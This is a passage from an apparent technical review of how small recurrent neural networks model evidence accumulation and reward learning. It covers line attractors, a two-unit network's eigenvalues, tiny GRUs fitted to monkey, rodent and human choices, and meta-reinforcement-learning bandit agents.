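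The mechanism works without a good line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained a second network to report its accumulated evidence throughout the trial, with an added "urgency" signal that drove it towards a decision. This network had one stable fixed point in each context and a curve of slow points along which the state drifted. A third network, which learned from strong stimuli without internal noise, developed a saddle between the two choices. In both networks, an input moved the state along the slow direction to the extent that it aligned with the selection vector.

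It is less clear that monkeys select evidence in this way. In one of the two animals, the response to colour looked much like the response to a choice, so the researchers could not tell whether there was a gate for colour. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted linear dynamical models to prefrontal recordings. They found that the recordings could be explained equally well by recurrent dynamics that changed with the context or by inputs that the context slightly altered. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* likewise refers to theoretical work showing that existing recordings are not enough to distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the sensory input. This uncertainty does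 not arise for the artificial network, because the researchers could compute both from its weights.

### Stimulus side and block side

Mante and colleagues' network had to keep its evidence until the end of a trial, so it needed an eigenvalue as close to 1 as possible (in discrete time). If the world changes between trials, a network also has to let old evidence fade. *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2020) studies a task of this kind from the International Brain Laboratory. A mouse sees a faint pattern on its left or right and reports the side. Trials come in blocks, and within a block the pattern appears on one side 80% of the time. Blocks last from 20 to about 100 trials, with a 0.02 probability of ending on each trial between those limits. The mouse gets no signal when a new block begins.

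A good player therefore has to infer the stimulus side within each trial and the block's favoured side over tens of trials. The block matters most when the stimulus is hard to see. In the simulated version, each trial has many time steps. At every step after the first, the network receives one noisy number for the left and one for the right, each with a standard deviation of 1. The number for the stimulus side has a mean between 0 and 2.5, fixed for the trial, and the other has a mean of 0. When both means are 0, only knowing the block can help. A third input carries feedback: +1 after a correct choice, −1 after a wrong one or a timeout, and −0.05 for each step of waiting.

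The network had 50 tanh units and chose a side once its output gave that side a probability above 0.9. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' conference poster, the training target at every step was the true stimulus side, and the training error covered several blocks at once. The network received feedback as an input, but its weights were not trained to maximize reward. The block side was never a target either, so the network learned to remember past trials only because this helped with later ones.

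The network's accuracy was close to that of two Bayesian models that had the structure of the task built in. The Bayesian observer received the same observations as the network, whose responses determined when each trial ended. The Bayesian actor used its own rule for when to respond. It took considerably longer than the network on faint stimuli, which partly explains its slightly higher accuracy. The network also slightly underweighted the block. On trials with no visible signal, the actor was right 80% of the time when the correct side matched the block and 20% when it did not. Both of the network's figures were somewhat closer to 50%.

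Most of the network's activity lay in a plane. The first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions along which activity varied most, explained 88.74% of its variance. Schaeffer and colleagues took the direction for stimulus side from the network's output weights. They found the direction for block side by training a classifier on the hidden state, and it was right on 82.6% of held-out data. A classifier that used only the plane did almost as well, at 82.5%.

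The two directions were 73° apart. The cosine of 73° is 0.29, so a movement along one direction also moves the state 29% as far along the other. At each step, the researchers compared the change in the state with the difference between the right and left observations. A difference of one unit moved the state by 0.84 along the stimulus direction and by 0.18 along the block direction. Each observation therefore updates both beliefs at once, with a step nearly five times as large for the stimulus belief, which changes faster.

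With the stimulus and feedback off, the network had a line attractor that ran mainly along the block direction, so it could hold a graded belief about the block between trials. The line tilted slightly towards the stimulus direction, so a belief that the block favoured the right started the network closer to answering "right" on the next trial. When a strong stimulus was on, the state instead flowed to a single attractor, where the beliefs about the block and the stimulus both favoured the side of the stimulus. This attractor existed only while the stimulus was on, much as the delta rule's fixed points depend on the reward.

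The Bayesian models update their block belief once per trial, after feedback reveals the true stimulus side, so each stimulus counts as one trial on the left or right, however strong it was. The network cannot postpone its update until feedback because its two beliefs share their dynamics, and a single strong stimulus moves its block belief too far. Averaged over trials, the network's block belief closely followed the Bayesian observer's, but it fluctuated more from one trial to the next.

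All these measurements come from one trained network. A reviewer objected to this in the published NeurIPS reviews (2020), and the authors replied that they had checked four networks, but they did not add statistics. The paper also reports similar results for networks with 100 and 250 units. So the general arrangement is probably reliable, but figures such as 73° may well differ between networks.

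### The learning rate of a two-unit copy

Schaeffer and colleagues also compressed the network into one with only two tanh units. They trained the small network to reproduce the large one's hidden states, projected onto the stimulus and block directions. Its first unit therefore stands for the stimulus belief s and its second for the block belief b, with positive values meaning "right". Its update is

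s(t+1) = tanh(0.54s + 0.31b − 0.19L + 0.20R + 0.005f),

b(t+1) = tanh(0.19s + 0.84b − 0.04L + 0.04R + 0.021f),

where L and R are the two observations and f is the feedback. The copy was correct on 86.87% of trials, compared with 85.50% for the original, after the researchers had chosen a suitable scale for its readout. A two-unit network trained directly on the task failed to recognise blocks, even with four times as many training steps. Two units are thus enough to perform the task, but ordinary training did not find the right weights for them.

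The copy is small enough for a calculation of its learning rate by hand. The figures below are worked out here from the published weights, which the paper gives without their eigenvalues. With no input, the state (0, 0) is a fixed point. The slope of tanh is 1 there, so the Jacobian is simply the recurrent matrix

J = [[0.54, 0.31], [0.19, 0.84]].

Its diagonal entries sum to 1.38 and its determinant is 0.3947, so its eigenvalues are about 0.975 and 0.405. At every step, activity shrinks by 60% along the fast direction and by 2.5% along the slow one. The slow direction has a time constant of about 40 steps, which is the time a displacement takes to shrink to 37% of its original size.

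The 40-step memory comes from the loop between the two units, in which the block belief and the stimulus belief support each other. No single entry of the matrix is close to the eigenvalue of 0.975. The block unit's weight onto itself is 0.84, which on its own would give a time constant of less than 6 steps. Setting either cross-connection to zero would change the eigenvalues to 0.84 and 0.54, and the 40-step memory would disappear. Using 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 as the forgetting rate of the block belief would therefore overestimate it more than sixfold.

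The loop also increases the effect of an observation. Suppose the network starts at (0, 0) and receives a single observation of R = 1, with the other inputs at zero. The stimulus belief jumps to 0.20 and the block belief to 0.04. Then the stimulus belief falls while part of it passes into the block belief, which rises to 0.072, then 0.083, and peaks at about 0.086 after three or four steps. After that, the block belief decays by 2.5% per step.

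The selection vector, here proportional to (0.44, 1), gives the size of the lasting effect directly. The initial jump (0.20, 0.04) splits into a slow part with a block belief of 0.097 and a fast part with a block belief of −0.057. At first, the fast part cancels more than half of the slow part's block belief. Once the fast part has decayed, the block belief is the same as if the observation had raised it to 0.097 at once and it had then decayed at the slow rate. About two thirds of this lasting effect comes from the push to the stimulus unit.

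Near (0, 0), the block belief behaves approximately like a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.025 per time step, except that each observation has a weight of 0.097 rather than 0.025. If trials took five steps each, about 12% of the block belief would decay from one trial to the next.

These figures are imprecise because Schaeffer and colleagues printed the weights to two decimals, and a time constant is very sensitive to the weights when the eigenvalue is close to 1. Raising all four recurrent weights by 0.005 gives a time constant of 65 steps, and lowering them by 0.005 gives 29. Schaeffer's slides for the conference talk (2020) show time constants of 56.65 for block side and 1.33 for stimulus side. Rounding could explain the first value but not the second, because the fast direction of the printed matrix has a time constant of 1.1. The slides may therefore describe a different fit.

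The linear description also fails when beliefs are strong. Under a constant observation of R = 1, the linear equations predict that the block belief will settle at 3.8, but tanh never exceeds 1. The two-unit network settles at a stimulus belief of 0.60 and a block belief of 0.55. Both beliefs point to the right, as they do at the large network's attractor. The network also forgets faster because tanh flattens. From a stimulus belief of 0.36 and a block belief of 0.50, one step without input lowers the block belief to 0.45, a loss of 9% instead of 2.5%.

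The Bayesian rule of Glaze and colleagues also forgets strong beliefs faster, but its leak varies over a much wider range. With a switch probability of 0.02 per trial and a stimulus that matches the block 80% of the time, the leak in log odds is 0.04 when the two sides are equally likely and about 0.75 after a long run of stimuli on one side. *Long overdue* (2021), a summary by the Fiete Lab, which led the work, describes the networks' solutions as non-Bayesian "simple linear filters over time". Near-Bayesian accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network, or a mouse, performs the Bayesian calculation.

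### Why this is not yet learning from reward

The researchers plotted how the 50-unit network's state moved under different inputs, and feedback about the last choice made little difference. In the two-unit copy, the feedback weights are only 0.005 and 0.021. A reward of 1 has a lasting effect of about 0.018 on the block belief, compared with 0.097 for an observation of 1.

The direction of this effect is an even clearer sign that the copy does not learn from reward. Both feedback weights and all four recurrent weights are positive, and tanh always rises with its input, so a reward can only move the two beliefs to the right. This is appropriate after a correct choice of the right side, but after a correct choice of the left side it moves the block belief away from the side that was just correct. A bandit player needs a reward to strengthen whichever option it chose, and the two-unit copy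 cannot do that in any state.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why training made so little use of feedback. The network usually chose correctly, so feedback seldom added information. Feedback is also harder to use than the observations, which indicate a side directly, whereas feedback has to be interpreted together with the choice. A reward after choosing right and a punishment after choosing left both mean that the correct side is right, while the other two combinations mean that it is left. No weighted sum of a choice signal and a feedback signal can separate these pairs, so a network has to combine the two signals nonlinearly.

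The network's block belief is therefore an estimate built from its inputs. Like a value estimate, it decays slowly and shifts by a fixed amount with each new input, but reward prediction errors do not correct it.

Mice may treat feedback in a similar way, although the evidence is preliminary. In *Neural population dynamics for hierarchical inference in mice*, Schaeffer, Bonacchi and colleagues (2021) derived four predictions from a continuous-time network, including that feedback from the previous trial should not affect how evidence accumulates. They report that brain-wide recordings from three mice matched all four. However, they chose these mice for their high performance, and performance varied widely between mice across 342 behavioural sessions. Mice that make more mistakes would have more to gain from feedback, so they would provide a stronger test.

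### A line attractor for every question

Mante and colleagues' network had to switch between two ways of weighing evidence. In *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, Triplett and Kay (2026) trained networks to switch between many such ways. Each network receives input showing when a few variables, such as A, B and C, turn on and off. A variable sometimes turns on by itself, and is more likely to turn on when its causes are active. A constant input specifies a question such as "does A cause B?", and the network answers yes or no. With three variables there are six such questions, and the networks answered correctly 95% of the time on average.

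Triplett and Kay searched for fixed points with the question input on and the observation inputs off. Each question had its own approximate line attractor, running from "false" to "true", and the largest eigenvalue along it was close to 1. Lines for questions about the same cause lay close together. The question also changed the direction of the selection vector, so the same observation could have opposite effects for different questions. For example, observing A and C active while B is inactive is evidence against A causing B but for A causing C.

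The effect of an observation also depended on where the network's state already was on the line. When the question was whether A causes B, seeing A and B together normally moved the state towards "true", but near the "false" end it moved the state further towards "false". Triplett and Kay attribute this to a selection vector that also changes direction along the line, and suggest that it may help the network settle on an answer. The network therefore has no single learning rate, even for one question and one kind of observation, because both the size and the sign of the update vary with the state.

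## Small networks fitted to animal and human choices

The networks described so far learned from correct answers, so their dynamics show one way of solving a task. To find out how a particular animal solves it, researchers can train a network to predict the animal's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards. The hidden state then summarises the parts of the animal's history that help predict its next choice, and the way this state changes describes how the animal learns. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) modelled individual animals with networks that often had only one to four units. If a network has only one or two units, a researcher can plot its entire update.

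### Fitting a network to one animal

On each trial, the network receives the last action, the state it led to and the reward. It updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action. Its units are gated recurrent units, or GRUs. From the input and the old hidden state, a GRU computes a candidate activity n and a gate z between 0 and 1. Its new activity is

(1 − z)n + zh,

where h is its old activity. With z = 0.8, for example, the unit replaces a fifth of its old activity with the candidate. Training adjusts the weights so that the network assigns as high a probability as possible to the choices the animal actually made.

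The animal data included 15,500 trials of reversal learning from two monkeys, 33,957 trials of the two-stage task from four rats, and 230,237 trials from 17 mice on a harder version of the two-stage task, in which the transition probabilities also reverse from time to time. Two further mouse datasets also came from these tasks. For comparison, Ji-An and colleagues fitted more than 30 classical models. Model-free models update the value of an action directly from the reward, as the delta rule does. Model-based models update the values of the states and calculate the value of each action from the transition probabilities. Bayesian models track the probability that a given option is currently the better one.

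A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while the classical models have between two and ten parameters. The extra weights could let a network fit noise in the data. To guard against this, the researchers used nested cross-validation. They divided each animal's trials into ten parts and set one aside for testing. They trained networks on eight of the other nine parts and used the ninth to choose settings such as when to stop training, repeating this until each of the nine had been used to choose settings. They then tested the best of the resulting networks on the part they had set aside. They ran the whole procedure ten times, setting aside a different part each time.

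On these unseen trials, the best network predicted choices better than any classical model in every dataset. Networks with two units predicted best on average for the monkeys, and networks with four did so for the mice in the harder two-stage task. Adding more units did not significantly improve the predictions, which suggests that a few numbers are enough to summarise the part of an animal's history that affects its choices. The networks also predicted choices better than ideal Bayesian observers, so the animals were not behaving optimally. Some of the improvements were small, and the method is interesting more for what the fitted networks reveal than for the gain in accuracy.

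The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the classical models, and did worse with fewer. People in such experiments often complete fewer than 200 trials. Ji-An and colleagues used knowledge distillation to reduce the number needed. They first trained a 20-unit "teacher" network on all the subjects, with an input that identified each one. They then trained a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's choice probabilities for a single subject. A probability of 0.7 carries more information than a single left or right choice, and the teacher's estimate also draws on what the subjects have in common. For one mouse, a student outperformed the best classical model with 350 trials, whereas a network trained without a teacher needed 3,000.

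### Reading a phase portrait

In a one-unit network with two actions, A₁ and A₂, the logit L = log(P(A₁)/P(A₂)) describes the whole state. It is positive when the agent prefers A₁ and negative when it prefers A₂. A phase portrait plots the change in the logit, ΔL, against its current value, with one curve for each input. Reversal learning has four inputs because either action can be rewarded or unrewarded. An input moves the agent towards A₁ where its curve is above zero and towards A₂ where it is below. A point where the curve crosses zero is a fixed point under that input, and it is stable if the slope there is between −2 and 0.

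For a delta rule on the logit scale, the curve is

ΔL = α(L* − L),

where L* is the logit at which the agent would settle if the same input kept coming. This is a straight line with slope −α that crosses zero at L*. A curve that bends means that the learning rate depends on the state. To measure it, Ji-An and colleagues define the effective learning rate at L as ΔL/(L* − L), the fraction of the distance to the fixed point that the agent covers in one trial. On the plot, it is the steepness of the straight line from the point on the curve to the crossing.

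Replacing the outcome with the fixed point in the earlier definition removes the problem of scale. In the two-unit example with doubled input weights, a reward moves the readout a fifth of the way to its fixed point. The learning rate is therefore 0.2, which matches the rate at which the network forgets, instead of the 0.6 given by the earlier definition.

The simplest model-free agent keeps the two action values opposite, so that Q(A₂) = −Q(A₁), and its logit is 2βQ(A₁), where β is the inverse temperature. Repeated rewards on A₁ bring Q(A₁) to 1 and the logit to 2β, while repeated rewards on A₂ bring the logit to −2β. A failure on either action shrinks both values and the logit towards 0. The portrait therefore has three attractors: a strong preference for A₁, a strong preference for A₂, and indifference. Its lines all have slope −α, and the two lines for failures coincide.

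A Bayesian agent that knows the reward probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 has only two attractors. A failure on A₁ gives it the same evidence as a reward on A₂, so every input pushes it towards one preference or the other rather than towards indifference. Its curves also bend. The agent uses the log-odds update with a switch probability described earlier, but its choice rule takes β(2p − 1) as the logit, where p is the probability that A₁ is better. The following figures show the effect of a reward on A₁ in two agents that settle at about the same logit. The model-free agent has α = 0.3, and the Bayesian agent has β = 3 and expects a switch with probability 0.02 per trial.

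| Logit before the reward | Change, model-free | Effective rate, model-free | Change, Bayesian | Effective rate, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.8 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| −0.8 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.57 |

The two agents differ most when a reward is unexpected. A model-free agent that strongly prefers A₂ changes its preference most when A₁ is rewarded, because the prediction error is large. A Bayesian agent with the same preference hardly changes it, since a single reward is weak evidence against a confident belief.

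On a bent curve, the effective learning rate at a point generally differs from the negative of the slope there. The Bayesian curve peaks near −0.8, so its slope there is zero, but a reward still moves the agent about a third of the way to its fixed point. The eigenvalue is one plus the slope, so here it is 1, which means that if two copies of the agent started with slightly different logits near −0.8, a reward would move both and leave the difference between them unchanged. The effective learning rate equals the negative of the slope at the fixed point and everywhere on a straight line.

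### What the monkey's network showed

Ji-An and colleagues plotted the phase portrait of a one-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices and compared it with the portraits of classical models fitted to the same choices. The network's portrait looked much more like the model-free model's than the Bayesian model's. Failures moved the network towards indifference between the actions, and unexpected rewards produced large changes in its preference. The network also did not treat a failure on one action as equivalent to a reward on the other.

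Three features matched none of the classical models. First, the curves bent, so the monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference. Second, the two curves for failures separated when the preference was strong, so the effect of a failure depended on which action the monkey had just taken. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to repeat a choice, or perseveration, that varies with the state. Third, the attractors for rewards on A₁ and on A₂ were at different distances from indifference. The monkey had a bias towards A₁ that appeared when it received rewards, which a constant side bias would not explain.

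A flexible model can produce oddly shaped curves by chance, so the authors checked these features in several ways. Networks trained on different subsets of an animal's data made consistent predictions. The authors also trained a separate network to distinguish choices generated by the fitted networks from choices generated by model-free models, then applied it to the animals' real choices. They report that this test and more targeted ones supported the new features. Some features appeared in several animals and others in only one.

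### Rewards that lead to indifference

A portrait of the two-stage task needs eight curves because the input also includes the state reached. Ji-An and colleagues summarise each curve by its preference setpoint, which is the logit at which the agent would settle if that input kept repeating, divided by the largest such logit. A setpoint of 1 means the strongest preference for A₁, −1 means the strongest preference for A₂, and 0 means indifference.

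Suppose a rat chooses A₁, which usually leads to state S₁, but this time the rat lands in S₂ and receives a reward. A model-free rat would become more likely to repeat A₁, because a reward followed it. A model-based rat would become more likely to choose A₂, the action that usually leads to S₂. In the fitted network, the setpoint for this input was close to zero, so the reward moved the rat towards indifference between the two actions. None of the classical models predicted this "reward-induced indifference". It appeared in several rats and mice, and was weaker in the harder two-stage task.

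Animals that showed the effect more strongly also performed better (ρ = 0.62, P = 0.008). These figures imply a sample of 17, the number of mice in the harder task. With so few animals, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. Indifference would be reasonable in that task because the transition probabilities sometimes reverse. After an unusual transition, a mouse can't tell whether it was a rare event, in which case it should switch actions, or a sign that A₁ now usually leads to S₂, in which case it should repeat A₁. This explanation doesn't apply to the rats, whose transition probabilities never reversed.

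### Two units and the drift to the other value

With two units, the logit no longer determines what happens next, because different hidden states can give the same logit. The researchers therefore drew a vector field for each input, with the two units' activities as axes and an arrow at each point showing how those activities change next. They restricted the readout so that each unit affected the score of only one action, which makes it possible to compare the units with the two action values of a classical model.

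In the standard model-free model, only the value of the chosen action changes, so every arrow runs parallel to an axis. After a failure on A₁, Q(A₁) shrinks towards zero and Q(A₂) stays the same. The arrows end on the line Q(A₁) = 0, and every point on this line is fixed under that input. The two-unit network fitted to a monkey also had line attractors, but after failures its arrows led to the diagonal, where the two units have equal activity. The value of the unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action, an effect called "drift-to-the-other".

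With the help of symbolic regression, a method that searches for short equations to match a set of data, they turned this pattern into a classical model. After a failure, the chosen value changes by

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α₀(Q(other) − Q(chosen)),

and the other value stays the same. After a reward, the model multiplies the chosen value by a constant and adds 1, and it lowers the other value slightly.

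The Jacobian for a failure on A₁ is [[1 − α₀, α₀], [0, 1]]. Its eigenvalue is 1 along the diagonal and 1 − α₀ in the direction of Q(A₁), so the diagonal is an exact line attractor under repeated failures. The selection vector is (0, 1), so the value of the action the monkey did not choose determines where on the line the state ends up, and the old value of the chosen action is eventually lost. Under repeated rewards the line attractor is only approximate, because the small reduction in the other value keeps moving the state along the line.

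Under this rule, failures alone can move the agent toward indifference but cannot reverse its preference. Suppose the chosen action has a value of 0.8 and the other 0.3. With a standard delta rule and α = 0.4, one failure lowers the chosen value to 0.48 and a second lowers it to 0.29, so the agent now prefers the other action. With drift-to-the-other and α₀ = 0.4, the value falls to 0.6, then to 0.48, and approaches 0.3 without ever reaching it. For its preference to reverse, the agent has to try the other action while still slightly preferring the first, and be rewarded for it. This agrees with the one-unit portrait, in which failures led to a logit of zero.

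If the delta rule uses the outcome as its target, the effective learning rate after a failure depends on the value of the action that was not taken. A chosen value of 0.8 moves 25% of the way to zero when the other value is 0.3, but only 10% when the other value is 0.6. If the chosen value is 0.3 and the other is 0.8, a failure raises the chosen value to 0.5, so the effective learning rate is negative. The delta rule still describes these changes well if its target is the other action's value instead of the outcome.

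Ji-An and colleagues found that a model-free model with this rule predicted the choices better than models in which values decay to zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. So the rule seems to account for most of the network's advantage. But the rule came from networks fitted to the same monkeys, so fitting it to other animals would be a stronger test.

For networks with more than two units, the researchers replaced the plots with a "dynamical regression". For each input, they fitted the change in each action's preference as a constant plus a weighted sum of all the current preferences. The weights form a matrix analogous to the Jacobian minus the identity matrix, but it describes average behaviour over the states the network visits rather than behaviour near one point. Drift-to-the-other appears as a negative weight on the chosen action's own preference and a positive weight on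 the alternative's.

They applied this method to networks distilled for thousands of people. Among 1,010 people who chose between three options, an outcome changed the preferences for all three, but affected the chosen option differently from the other two. Among 918 people who chose between four options with drifting payoffs, a reward sometimes lowered the values of the unchosen options. Adding these effects to classical models improved their fit in both tasks. The human networks predicted choices best with 5 to 20 units, more than the animal networks needed, probably because both the tasks and people's strategies were more complex.

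### The portrait of a trained agent

Phase portraits can also describe agents trained to earn rewards. Ji-An and colleagues trained one with meta-reinforcement learning, the method Wang and Kurth-Nelson used for their bandit network. The agent had 48 long short-term memory units, another gated type, and played the two-stage task. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities had a 0.025 chance of swapping on each trial. The agent earned 0.64 rewards per trial on average. Random choice would earn 0.5, and always choosing the correct action would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

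The agent's phase portrait resembled that of a one-dimensional Bayesian model, which tracks only the probability that one of the states is better. It did not resemble the portraits of model-based reinforcement learning models, and it also differed from those of animals on the same task. Earlier work had concluded that such agents use model-based reinforcement learning, based on their prediction errors and how often they repeated an action after each kind of trial, but different strategies can produce the same patterns.

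The trained agent did not match the Bayesian model perfectly. In the Bayesian model, the logit and the input together determine the next change in the logit. In the trained agent, the same logit and input could be followed by a range of changes, so each curve split into several parallel ones. The agent's hidden state therefore held information about past inputs that its current belief did not capture, and this information affected its updates. The authors call this a "history effect". Partway through training, the agent's dynamics did not resemble any known cognitive model.

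### Two lines for two slot machines

When rewards can take many values, there are too many inputs to draw a curve for each. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks the fixed point as the reward varies. It uses data from 641 people who completed around 600,000 trials of the Horizon task between them. In each game, a person chooses between two slot machines whose payoffs vary around different unknown averages. The instructions dictate the first four choices, and the person then makes either one or six free choices. With six, trying the less familiar machine first can be worthwhile.

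The researchers trained a teacher network on everyone's data, then distilled it into a two-dimensional student network for each person. They used Sussillo and Barak's method to search for fixed points while holding the action and reward constant, and repeated the search for each combination of the two. The fixed points for each action formed a line, with one point for each size of reward. The angle between the two lines indicates how a person's two values change together.

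In a model-free model with two separate values, repeatedly choosing the left machine and receiving r brings the left value to r, because the update α(r − Q) is zero only there. Forgetting makes the right value decay to 0, so the fixed point is (r, 0). As r varies, this point moves along the horizontal axis and the right machine's fixed point, (0, r), moves along the vertical axis, so the two lines meet at 90°. In a model that keeps the two values opposite, the fixed points are (r, −r) for the left machine and (−r, r) for the right. A larger reward moves these points in opposite directions, so the angle between the directions is 180°.

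Angles between 90° and 180° correspond to partial coupling. If a reward of r on one machine brings the other machine's value to −κr, where κ lies between 0 and 1, the two directions are (1, −κ) and (−κ, 1), and the angle between them is 90° + 2 arctan κ. An angle of 120° corresponds to κ = 0.27, and κ = 0.5 gives 143°. Xiong and colleagues found a range of angles across people. Of their three examples, one had almost opposite lines, another had nearly perpendicular lines, and the third fell in between. Fitting only one of the two classical models to everybody would miss these differences. Because the student networks learned from a teacher trained on the whole group, the method may understate how much people differ.

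Xiong and colleagues call these lines "line attractors", but a researcher traces them out by varying the input, as in the two-unit delta-rule network. Their angle shows how rewards are shared between the two values, but not how long a person would retain those values without new rewards or how fast the values approach the line.

The same fixed points also show how much a person values a reward. The researchers plotted the logit at each fixed point against the size of the reward. A standard model-free model gives a straight line. In the fitted networks the shape varied between people, and some curves resembled those of prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it. The reference point is the reward at which the logit is zero. If it were 45 points, winning 40 would make the person less inclined to choose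 that machine again. The slope of the curve again combines sensitivity to reward with consistency of choice.

*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, suggests a limit to what such networks can explain. Luo and colleagues fitted several kinds of network to Horizon data from 1,392 people. The networks predicted choices better than the standard logistic model, and a GRU with two units achieved a little over half of the largest improvement. But all of them predicted the first free choice less accurately when people had six free choices than when they had one. In the versions given each person's identity, average accuracy was 76% with six choices and 82% with one. The extra variability could be real randomness, although Luo and colleagues point out that it might also depend on things they did not measure, such as eye movements or boredom.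 They did not examine the networks' fixed points.

### From choices to the brain

A network fitted to choices describes behaviour, but the fitting does not link its units to neurons. The two-unit network has one unit for each action because the researchers restricted its readout that way. A brain could follow the same drift-to-the-other rule while spreading each value across thousands of cells.

The number of units in a network also may not match the number of variables an animal uses. Ji-An and colleagues note that a network may miss a variable that changes very slowly or has little effect in the available data. It may also need extra units to reproduce strongly nonlinear dynamics that depend on only a few variables.

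Fitted networks can still suggest what to look for in neural recordings. Radmard (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained networks to reproduce behaviour in a cognitive task, including characteristic errors. The networks' dynamics matched qualitative features that others had already reported in recordings from macaques. Networks trained to perform the task optimally did not show these features, nor did networks fitted to only a few summary measures of behaviour. The details of an animal's mistakes therefore seem to contain information about the mechanism that optimal performance does not. D’Ambrogio, Grohn and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, used symbolic regression to extract an interpretable model of how people evaluate information, and related it to both choices and brain activity.

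Results like these support matching a model's variables to the activity of a population of neurons, but not matching its individual units to individual cells. For the monkeys, one could decode the value of an unrewarded action from many neurons at once and test whether it moves towards the value of the alternative or towards zero.

### The curves that one unit can draw

The fitted portraits also depend on the equation of the GRU. Subtracting the old activity from the new gives the change in one unit:

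Δh = (1 − z)(n − h).

The factor 1 − z is always positive, so a fixed point can occur only where the candidate n equals h. Because the candidate comes from a tanh function, it lies between −1 and 1, so every curve must cross zero at least once and only within that range. A one-unit GRU would therefore have a fixed point under repeated reward even if the animal's preference grew with every reward and never levelled off. The model guarantees an attractor for each input, but the attractor's position is a finding about the animal. For example, the equation does not force the monkey's failures to lead to indifference.

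An ordinary GRU also uses the same recurrent weights for every input, which limits how much the curves can differ in shape. Ji-An and colleagues introduced a "switching" GRU with separate weights for each combination of action, state and reward. With one unit, it consistently predicted animal choices better than the ordinary GRU, so they used it for their one-unit results. The two versions performed about equally well with two or more units.

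Despite the GRU's limits, tiny networks predicted the simulated choices of model-free, model-based and Bayesian agents as well as the models that had generated them. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, found a wide range of behaviour in small GRU networks, including stable oscillations and several attractors at once. Oscillations in continuous time need at least two dimensions, so a single unit has fewer possibilities. These results do not guarantee that a small GRU can express a strategy nobody has thought of yet.

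For some tasks, another architecture works better. Xiong (2023), in *Distilling Human Decision-Making Dynamics*, compared small networks on a human exploration task and found that low-rank networks, whose recurrent weights act along only a few directions, did better than GRUs. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, allow much more varied curves. Each variable x in their network follows

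x ← (1 − w)x + wu,

which is a delta rule with target u and learning rate w. A separate small neural network computes both u and w from the inputs and all the variables, so either can depend on the state in complicated ways. To keep the result readable, training penalises every piece of information that the network carries forward or uses in an update.

Miller and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 artificial trials from an agent that learned two action values with α = 0.3. The trained network used only two of its five available variables. These closely followed the agent's two values, and each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding action. The method fitted rats' choices in a two-armed bandit task about as well as both the best hand-built model and an unrestricted network.

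## Agents trained to learn bandits through their activity

The tiny networks in the last section imitated choices that animals and people had already made. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network instead learns to earn rewards on many related tasks, and the training does not specify how it should learn each new one. The trained agents therefore show what kind of value update a recurrent network develops when it is trained only to earn rewards.

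### The two loops

*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as two loops. In the outer loop, the training program picks a random task, such as a bandit with new payoff probabilities, and later adjusts the weights so that the agent earns more on tasks of this kind. In the inner loop, the agent plays that task, repeatedly making a choice and seeing the outcome. For testing, the researchers switch off the outer loop, and the agent plays new tasks with fixed weights.

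With its weights fixed, the agent can respond differently to the same input on two trials only if its hidden state has changed. The program resets the hidden state at the start of each episode, so it keeps no memory of the previous bandit. Only the hidden state can carry information about which arm is better in the current episode, while the weights contain a general procedure for responding to outcomes.

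Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested whether an agent had merely memorised responses to the payoff probabilities it trained on. They used a two-choice task from monkey experiments, in which a reward becomes more likely the longer a target goes unchosen, and left two ranges of payoff probability out of training. When tested in those ranges, the agent still divided its choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the rewards, as monkeys do.

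### The bandit agent

In most of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations, the agent had 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, all connected to one another. An LSTM unit copies its stored value from one step to the next by default. Gates computed at each step set how much of that value the unit keeps, how much new input it adds and how much of the result it outputs. The agent received the current observation, its last action and its last reward, and it produced a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

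The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, compares the rewards that follow an action with the agent's estimate of them. If the rewards are higher than the estimate, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in similar circumstances. A reward prediction error therefore drives the outer loop. The algorithm does not specify a prediction error or a learning rate for the inner loop, so if the trained agent behaves as though it had them, that behavior must come from its dynamics.

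On a bandit with payoff probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the trained agent lost about as little reward to wrong choices as standard bandit algorithms, including Gittins indices, which compute optimal choices. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it took longer to settle on one arm. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained the agent on bandits whose two probabilities always summed to 1, it found the better arm faster.

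This constraint lets the agent learn about both arms from each trial and reduces what it has to remember. Suppose every payoff probability is equally likely beforehand, and the left arm pays on the first trial. The best estimate for the left arm rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the arms are independent, the estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2, so the gap between them is 1/6. If the probabilities sum to 1, the estimate for the right arm falls to 1/3, and the gap is twice as large. An ideal player of independent arms needs four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. When the probabilities sum to 1, two counts are enough, because a loss on the right arm is equivalent to a win on the left.

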